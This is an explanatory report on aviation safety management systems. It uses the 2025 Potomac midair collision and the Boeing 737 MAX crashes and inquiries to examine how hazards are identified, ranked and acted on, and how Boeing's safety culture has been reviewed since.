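Hazard reports do little good unless someone is responsible for acting on them. An organization with a safety management system (SMS) assigns that responsibility, ranks the hazards and checks whether the fixes worked. Researchers have found only modest evidence that these systems prevent accidents, and the 2025 collision near Washington happened in airspace run by an agency that had an SMS.

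### The four components

ICAO describes the system in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The FAA's version for companies is Part 5 of its regulations. Both have the same four components:

- Safety policy: management puts its safety objectives in writing, states who may accept how much risk, and names an accountable executive. Under Part 5, this person must have final authority over operations and control the money and staff, which rules out a safety manager without a budget.
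- Safety risk management: staff describe a hazard, estimate how bad its outcome could be and how likely, and choose controls. They do this before introducing a new procedure or system, and whenever monitoring reveals a new hazard.
- Safety assurance: the company uses flight data, audits, investigations and confidential employee reports to check whether the controls work. If one doesn't, the hazard goes back to risk management.
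- Safety promotion: the company trains its staff and tells them about hazards and the reasons for changes.

Annex 19 covers international airlines, maintenance and training organizations, airports, air traffic services, and companies that design or build aircraft. In 2010, the year after a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, Congress ordered U.S. airlines to adopt SMS. The FAA issued Part 5 in 2015 and gave airlines until 2018 to comply. In 2024 it extended the rule to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies, and manufacturers that hold both the design and the production approval for the same product. Existing companies in these groups have until May 28, 2027 to comply. Boeing already had a voluntary SMS. The FAA's air traffic organization follows internal orders with the same four components.

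### One hazard through the whole cycle

Suppose an airline flew 900 approaches into one airport in a quarter. Its flight-data monitoring shows that the aircraft was still too high or too fast at 1,000 feet on 72 of them, or 8 percent, compared with 3 percent at its other airports. Two pilots have reported that controllers there keep arrivals high until late to avoid traffic from a neighboring airfield.

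The safety staff start by describing the hazard. "Unstable approaches" would only name the symptom. They write instead that late descent clearances leave crews high and fast near the ground, and that a crew that continues may land long and run off the runway. A panel of pilots, safety staff and managers then scores that outcome for severity and likelihood. ICAO's safety manual offers a sample matrix, which companies can adapt:

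| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
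| Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The panel rates an overrun as hazardous because it could seriously injure people and wreck the aircraft. The airline has never had one at this airport, but other carriers have had a few on similar runways, so the panel rates the likelihood as remote. Together, these ratings make the risk "tolerable", which means the airline may keep flying there if it controls the risk.

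The best control would remove the cause, so the airline tells the air traffic facility about the problem and asks for earlier descents. Part 5 requires the airline to notify outside parties who could help. Because the talks may take months, the airline also tells crews to slow down and lower the landing gear earlier at this airport, and reminds them that they must go around if their approach is not stable at 1,000 feet. More go-arounds could send more aircraft climbing into the neighboring airfield's traffic, so the panel must assess that risk too.

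The director of flight operations becomes the named owner, with a deadline for each control. The safety manager keeps the record but would be a poor owner because he cannot change how the pilots fly. The panel picks two indicators. The first is the share of approaches that are unstable at 1,000 feet, with a target of under 4 percent, and the second is the share of those unstable approaches that end in a go-around. The second is needed because the first could improve while crews still landed from nearly every unstable approach, as Klinect's observers found they usually do.

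At the review six months later, 31 of the latest quarter's 880 approaches were unstable, or 3.5 percent, down from 8 percent. A drop that large would very rarely happen by chance, but better weather might cause it, so the panel also compared the figure with the same season a year earlier. The hazard would stay open if crews still rarely went around from unstable approaches. If the rate had not fallen, the director would have needed a stronger control, such as having crews refuse late clearances.

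### Rare catastrophes on a risk matrix

If the panel in this example had called the overrun catastrophic, the same likelihood would have made the risk intolerable. Two sensible panels could easily disagree about that label. Data can settle such disagreements for common events, but there is hardly any for rare disasters. ICAO's sample scale describes an improbable event as very unlikely and not known to have occurred. A new kind of catastrophe can fit that description until it happens, and the matrix rates an improbable catastrophe as tolerable.

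Better guesses would not fix another problem with risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that sorting risks into a few categories hides large differences between them. Suppose an airline has a minor mishap that costs $20,000 and happens 50 times a year, and faces a $1 billion crash once in 200 years. The average annual loss is $1 million from the mishaps and $5 million from the crash, but both risks can be rated tolerable. Cox also showed that when more severe risks are less frequent, as is common in safety work, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

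Splitting a risk into parts can also hide its total size. A crash with twenty possible causes may appear as twenty separate hazards, each extremely improbable, and nobody adds them up. For catastrophes, a company does better to estimate the total risk from near misses and from how often each safeguard fails. The estimate will be rough, but it uses evidence that exists before the first accident.

### What the effectiveness studies found

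Australia's regulator has required scheduled airlines to have an SMS since 2009. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, later published *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012). The review found 2,009 articles, but only 37 were directly relevant. Of these, 23 concerned workplace health and safety, and only 14 looked at systems meant to prevent rare disasters. Very few of the 37 came from transport.

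Nineteen studies used objective measures such as accidents or employees' behavior. Several found significantly lower accident rates at organizations with a certified SMS, but well-run or wealthy companies may be more likely to seek certification. Their results also differed on which components mattered most. The other 18 studies relied on what people said about safety where they worked. These often identified management commitment and safety communication as important, though employees who like their managers may rate everything else more highly.

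Thomas concluded that an SMS appears to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. That seems reasonable for workplace injuries, which are common enough to count, but 14 studies of rare disasters are weak support for applying the conclusion to airline crashes. He was more skeptical about the systems' origins. He wrote that in the 1970s regulators began moving responsibility for safety from government inspectors to companies, the companies asked what they had to do, and the regulators bundled together whatever looked like good practice. He called the result "arbitrary". In *SMS Under the Microscope*, Darby (2013) discussed the review in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine and asked whether the concept had been "oversold".

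More recent evidence comes largely from accident investigations. Several of these found significant problems in how aviation organizations set up and used an SMS, which led the ATSB to begin its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*. The study, which is still under way, will document common deficiencies rather than measure whether airlines with an SMS crash less often. That would be very hard to measure now, because crashes are rare and few comparable airlines still operate without an SMS.

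### The collision near Washington

At about 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route beside Reagan National Airport. A PSA Airlines jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the tower asked its crew to circle to runway 33, which took it across the helicopter's path. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that one controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters.

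The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, but he was probably looking at a different aircraft. Poor radio reception had kept the crew from hearing that the jet was circling. When the controller later told them to pass behind it, a crew member was pressing the transmit switch, which blocked the instruction. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter route's maximum altitude was 200 feet, but the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low.

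Afterward, the NTSB collected the evidence of danger that already existed:

| Source | Period | What it showed near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| FAA radar data | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 15,214 passes between airliners and helicopters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically |
| Closest of these passes | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance commands | Apr. 2023–Mar. 2025 | About 15 a month |
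| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | Feb. 2020–Oct. 2024 | 85 about close calls with helicopters |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan. 2011–Aug. 2023 | 26 about such close calls |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar. 2013–Mar. 2024 | 90 about such close calls |
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 about such close calls |

In one ASRS report from April 2024, an airline pilot described a collision warning on approach. A helicopter had passed about 300 feet below, and the controller had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested separating helicopter and airplane traffic better.

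Texas Public Radio's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025) reports that the airport had 944,179 commercial operations over the same 39 months. That works out to one close pass for every 62 operations and one very close pass for about every 11,100. A close pass was not necessarily a near miss, because the rules allowed pilots to keep clear of each other by eye and the radar data do not show whether they were doing so.

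The absence of collisions in those 39 months was weak evidence of safety, because even at a true rate of almost one a year there would have been about a 5 percent chance of none. The very close passes would have been more informative. There were about 26 a year, so if one in 500 led to a collision, there would be one roughly every 19 years, and if one in 2,000 did, one every 76 years. Both fractions are guesses, but even the lower risk is hard to accept for an accident that can kill everyone aboard an airliner. A panel that looked only at past collisions could have rated a collision improbable on ICAO's sample matrix, and therefore tolerable.

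### Why nobody acted

FAA software that scanned radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 of them around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. According to the NTSB, the staff who reviewed them concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classed none as a near midair collision. They did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events. The agency also had no standard measure for deciding when aircraft were too close. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators, after the investigation ended, that the FAA still had no simple definition of a close call.

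PSA had the SMS that Part 5 required, but the system did not identify an unusual risk of collision at the airport because PSA had only some of the evidence. It reviewed its pilots' reports and the collision warnings in its own cockpits, often several months late, and had no access to the FAA's radar-based measures. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

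The tower controllers had recognized the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 in the area where the 2025 accident happened, controllers formed a working group. It proposed moving Route 4 or eliminating the section beside the airport. Senior managers did not adopt the idea, and members recalled that they never explained why. The group also wanted to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, partly because it used that term for places on the ground. The FAA's rules called for a yearly review of the helicopter charts, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one.

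In The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*, Homendy says that managers "squashed" the tower's concerns and that people in the FAA feared retaliation for talking to investigators on the record. Employees said managers had discouraged some reports because the reports made the facility "look bad".

### The FAA's and the Army's safety management

The FAA's air traffic organization had a well-documented safety policy, but the NTSB found significant gaps in the other three SMS components: risk management, assurance and promotion. Controllers had described the hazard and proposed a control, but nobody with the power to move the route took responsibility for the hazard, and no indicator tracked it. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the placement of the route and the failure to review it or act on recommendations. It also included the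 tower's workload, too much reliance on pilots to see other aircraft, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to follow and fully integrate its SMS as a contributing factor.

The Army was only beginning to set up its own version of an SMS. It did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that they routinely flew above the maximum altitude on the routes near the airport. Its near-miss database had 24 reports from October 2019 through February 2025, none of them from the Washington airport. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

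The Army's experience suggests that a just culture alone does not get people to report. Its pilots filed few reports, yet they and other frontline staff told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors. Fear therefore does not seem to be the reason. The NTSB could not say why the pilots filed so few reports, and it recommended that the Army survey them. Research on other pilots suggests that they are put off by the effort of filing a report and doubt that anything will change. Some of the Army's pilots may also not have known how close they had come to an airliner.

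In November 2026, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, published *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, a review that Congress had requested. It found that the FAA often corrected breaches of procedure without examining the conditions behind them, and did not consistently check whether its fixes had reduced the risk. It also found that the Army's risk assessment before the accident flight did not explicitly list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. The review built on the NTSB's investigation, so its agreement with the NTSB is not fully independent confirmation.

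The committee also found, more worryingly, that some of the hazards remained nearly two years later. The FAA had removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport in March 2025. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026. The National Academies want the FAA to publish a full assessment of safety and capacity before Congress allows any more flights at the airport.

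Both reviews treat the collision mainly as a failure to practice safety management properly and recommend more of it. The FAA plans a single SMS for the whole agency. The Air Current reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed to audit the air traffic organization's system and planned to start by September 2026. The diagnosis of poor practice is convincing for the FAA, because the controllers had found the hazard and following the agency's own process would have meant dealing with it. As a general defense of SMS, though, it can excuse any failure, because no accident can count against the system if every accident is blamed on incomplete implementation. PSA is harder for supporters of SMS to explain, because the airline had the required system and still missed the risk, for lack of data that the FAA held.

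### The safety record

A common reply is that one terrible accident should not obscure how safe US airlines are. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* describes a dispute over a 2026 magazine article that said the foundations of that safety record might be weakening. The NTSB complained that the article had distorted its remarks and said that "aviation remains incredibly safe". US passenger airlines had no major fatal accident between the Colgan crash in 2009 and the Washington collision in 2025. James Fallows, who wrote the article, agreed that air travel was still phenomenally safe by every statistical measure.

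Other figures also show no general decline in safety. US civil aviation had about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 and 4.5 in 2024, though these figures include private flying as well as airlines. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, fell from 33 per million takeoffs and landings in 2023 to 26 in 2026, as of late that year. The drop may reflect better prevention, but the rate does not measure how close aircraft came to each other.

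The reply is right about the risk to an ordinary passenger, but it is much weaker evidence that SMS deserves the credit. The long run without a major crash began nine years before the FAA required airlines to have an SMS. Some airlines had adopted one earlier, but aircraft, warning systems and training were also improving. A low national accident rate can also hide a serious local hazard. For example, the rate did not include the 15,214 close passes near Washington between October 2021 and December 2024.

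## Official inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes

An airline can train its crews well and act on their reports, but it still relies on the manufacturer to explain how the aircraft can fail. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing engineers had asked about these weaknesses before the aircraft entered service, so investigators examined both the design and how Boeing and the FAA handled doubts.

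The main inquiries covered different parts of the story:

- Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019. Ethiopian investigators published an interim report on the second in March 2020 and a final one in December 2022.
- The NTSB took part in both investigations because the aircraft was American. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond.
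- The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) deals with how the FAA approved the flight controls. The review's members, whom Bellamy (2019) lists, came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.
- The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation that drew on two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records.
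- The Transportation Department's inspector general reported on the FAA's oversight of Boeing in June 2020 and February 2021.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines to compete with a new Airbus. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and placement of these engines led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s.

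The new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

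Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. If the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. To disable MCAS, they had to flip two cutout switches, and could then move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. That version needed signals from both an angle-of-attack sensor and an acceleration sensor to activate, and could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. Boeing also dropped the acceleration requirement, so one false angle-of-attack reading could activate MCAS.

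### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali replaced a 737 MAX's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit worked out what was going on. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew flew on to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, the captain reported airspeed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or the cutout switches.

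A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610. They received the same warnings, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly the last few times, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people aboard died.

In early November, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after some had asked about it. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

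On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight recorder suggests they used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they apparently restored electric power to the stabilizer and gave two brief nose-up commands. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive. All 157 people aboard died.

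### Why one sensor seemed enough

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a lower grade than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, but the standards for a major failure are much looser. Indonesian investigators concluded that the "major" rating had made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.

The rating in turn depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would notice the stabilizer moving, pull back on the controls and immediately re-trim the aircraft, using the cutout switches if the problem continued. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading, so these pilots had no shaking column and no warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air and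 Ethiopian crews had to deal with all of this at once, soon after takeoff. None of the crews, including the one that survived, responded as Boeing had assumed.

The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to account for every alert that a failure could set off, and the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It treated the problem as broader than the MAX. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

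Boeing had some evidence against its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows about four seconds. This was a good reason to test other pilots, although one slow reaction does not show how long a typical pilot would take. The House Transportation Committee found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to do so.

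Boeing told the NTSB that after it expanded MCAS in 2016, pilots had tried the new version in a simulator and the hazard rating had not changed. The House committee's staff found that Boeing had not repeated its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. These accounts differ slightly, but both can be true, because testing how pilots react to a moving stabilizer does not show how easily a faulty sensor could make it move.

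### Missing from the manual

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

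According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. On March 30, 2016, within hours of senior managers approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether the approval and the request were coordinated.

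That August, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing defended omitting MCAS, arguing that the system did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed. But the procedure Boeing relied on required pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer, and MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently instead of continuously.

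Boeing also withheld information about a faulty alert on the MAX. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display. Boeing realized in August 2017 that the alert was missing on more than 80 percent of the fleet. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix the error, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about it until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, but the alert was part of the design that the FAA had approved.

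### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates some of this work to manufacturers' employees under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing calls these employees authorized representatives. One might, for example, review a safety analysis and decide on the FAA's behalf whether it meets the rules. They often know the design better than anyone at the FAA, but Boeing pays them, and Boeing managers decide their promotions.

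In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, the people the FAA relied on to be independent. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The survey measured perceived pressure rather than how often managers applied it, and it covered representatives across the company, not just those on the MAX.

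The FAA's own safety staff were not much more confident. In a draft survey report from 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent cited fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. Some also described managers overruling the FAA's technical experts in Boeing's favor. An authorized representative who doubted a decision therefore had reason to wonder whether the FAA would support him.

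The House committee documented four instances in which it believed authorized representatives on the MAX program failed to represent the FAA's interests. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, one agreed with the plan to play down MCAS, and another knew about the missing alert. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though it acknowledged that not every case broke a rule.

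The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached similar conclusions about the arrangement. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals for certifying it. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives and, according to Insurance Journal (2019), too few FAA specialists on the project. Boeing's documents described MCAS piecemeal, so the FAA never evaluated it as a complete system.

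The inspector general found that communication had also failed inside the FAA. The agency's flight test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements said they did not. In 2021 he reported that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the ODA arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

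### Questions that Boeing closed

Several engineers did raise doubts while the design could still change:

- In 2013, an engineer proposed a computer-calculated airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might lead the FAA to require simulator training.
- In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing went on to deliver the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.
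- In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft on a test flight. An authorized representative raised concerns about this and about false sensor readings. His colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them, and he did not tell the FAA.
- After the same flight, another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

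That last reply comes close to describing the Lion Air crash, but its writer does not seem to have recognized the danger. These engineers did better than the many co-pilots who say nothing, because they asked the right questions, but their questions had no effect, like the flight engineer's remarks on United 173. An airline co-pilot has a standard next step when a captain dismisses a concern. The representative could have gone to the FAA, but he would have had to bypass colleagues who had just told him he was wrong.

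The questions also did not reach the person with the authority to change the design. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee's staff he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on the program's engineers, although none of them reported to him.

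### Maintenance and the crews

Boeing's design was one of several things that went wrong before the Lion Air crash. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and they could not confirm that the mechanic who installed it had tested it properly afterward. The photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. If the captain of the previous flight had reported everything that happened on it, Lion Air might have grounded the aircraft or at least warned the next crew. The airline had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016.

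The investigators also criticized how the Flight 610 crew worked together. The captain had been countering MCAS successfully but handed the controls to the co-pilot without clearly explaining what he had been doing. The co-pilot's shorter commands were not enough to counter it. The investigators described this as ineffective crew resource management and noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in the pilots' training.

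Ethiopia's final report attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB and French investigators, who had taken part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report said too little about the crew. The pilots had left the engines at takeoff power, and the aircraft flew so fast that the stabilizer wheel was very hard to turn by hand. The co-pilot had earned his commercial license three months earlier and had 207 hours on the 737. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck it.

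Better maintenance would probably have prevented the Lion Air crash, and better flying might have prevented either one. But sensors sometimes fail at well-run airlines too, and a safe design has to allow for crews who are confused or slow. Three of the four pilots each had more than 4,000 hours on the 737, so inexperience explains only part of the crashes. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt on the "gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews faced. He stressed that the NTSB's 2019 report did not judge the pilots' actions.

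### Whether Boeing followed the rules

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with certification rules. Indonesian investigators accepted that the single-sensor design of MCAS met the requirements, given Boeing's assumptions about pilots. A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process and that the system of delegation was sound. The House committee concluded instead that rules which allow such an aircraft must be flawed. These positions are compatible, because an aircraft can comply with the rules and still be unsafe when the rules contain the same mistaken assumption as its design.

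Compliance with the rules is a weaker defense of what Boeing chose to tell people. The rules may not have required Boeing to report a test pilot's slow reaction, but withholding the result left the FAA and the airlines with less reason to question the design. As for the missing alert, the FAA's acting administrator said that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with the alert working.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report alone, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called it "partisan". The report's language is harsh, but it quotes dated emails and minutes that readers can judge for themselves. A Republican-led Senate committee also published a critical report that December. When Zonebourse, a French investment site, asked Boeing in 2026 about a documentary on the company's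 safety culture, Boeing replied that some of the allegations made over the years were unfounded and that it had dealt with others or was still working on them.

### The fraud case

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. Those officials decided what training pilots would need. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance program.

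Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked to remove MCAS from the manual. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, he had messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

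Hindustan Times' *As Boeing 737 Max faces FAA scrutiny over possible fuselage cracks* (2026) traces the case after that. In 2024, a few months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025, the two sides settled on a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families, put about $455 million into compliance and safety, and hire an independent compliance consultant.

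Some families objected that Boeing was avoiding accountability. O'Connor had earlier said that Boeing's crime might be considered the deadliest corporate crime in US history. He dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, saying that he disagreed with the decision but lacked the power to block it. Some of the families then asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal. Boeing has admitted to a deception, but no court has convicted the company or any of its employees over the MAX.

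### Whether culture was the cause

The House committee saw the crashes as the product of a company that put its schedule and costs ahead of safety. Employees appear to have felt this pressure. Managers on the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 program that exhausted staff were making mistakes and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. When he suggested pausing production, as the military would, he says he was told that the military was not a profit-making organization. He retired that August, and after the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board, which never replied.

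Pierson's story is good evidence of how Boeing treated bad news, but weaker evidence of why the aircraft crashed. He worked in production and knew nothing about MCAS. The faulty Lion Air sensor came from an outside repair shop, and a manufacturing fault in the Ethiopian aircraft is only one of two competing explanations for its sensor failure.

Like most accident investigators, the committee's staff searched for warnings about a system they already knew had failed, which weakens their evidence about the design. Nobody has compared the MAX with an aircraft that had no such crashes to see whether Boeing dismissed more concerns on the MAX or gave worse reasons for doing so. In its 2021 agreement, the Justice Department said the misconduct it had investigated was not "pervasive across the organization". That judgment was about deceiving the FAA, so it does not rule out a wider problem with schedules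 and costs, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's claim of a "culture of concealment".

The case for blaming Boeing's culture is strongest on what the company disclosed about MCAS. The 2013 minutes directly link the plan to play down MCAS to the cost of certification and training, and the Southwest contract shows how much money was at stake. No comparable document shows that anyone chose a single sensor to save money while understanding the danger. The engineers may have believed their own assumption about pilots, as the FAA did. But Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which gave it a reason not to test that assumption rigorously, because a finding that pilots needed practice would have been expensive.

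## Reviews of Boeing's safety culture since the crashes

Boeing promised the FAA a safety management system (SMS) three years before the first MAX crash. By January 2024, when a panel blew off another MAX in flight, Boeing had an SMS, a confidential reporting portal and a chief safety officer. Outside reviewers have examined these reforms several times and mostly found that Boeing had written procedures faster than employees had learned to use or trust them.

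### Promises and reforms

In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers whether it should require an SMS. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* reproduces Boeing's reply. The company embraced the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". It wanted adoption to be voluntary, and its main concern was that new rules might disrupt safety processes that already worked. The FAA's 2015 SMS rule covered only airlines.

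That December, Boeing's commercial airplane division pledged to adopt an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA. Boeing paid $12 million and accepted five years of performance targets, with further penalties if it missed them. The FAA (2021) later charged it another $5.4 million because it had missed some targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority.

Boeing also paid $1.21 million to settle two cases about pressure on its authorized representatives, the employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2020) had alleged that managers at the company's South Carolina plant interfered with their work. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the allegations included harassing people to inspect faster, threatening to replace them, and denying a promotion interview to a manager who had reported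 undue pressure.

After the MAX crashes, Boeing changed its organization considerably:

- In 2019 the board created a permanent safety committee and had all engineers report up to the chief engineer. The company opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports.
- In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did. The FAA accepted the commercial division's voluntary SMS as meeting the intent of its own rules and ICAO's standards.
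- In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the management of authorized representatives from the design engineers and business units.
- In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives who had concerns about their work.

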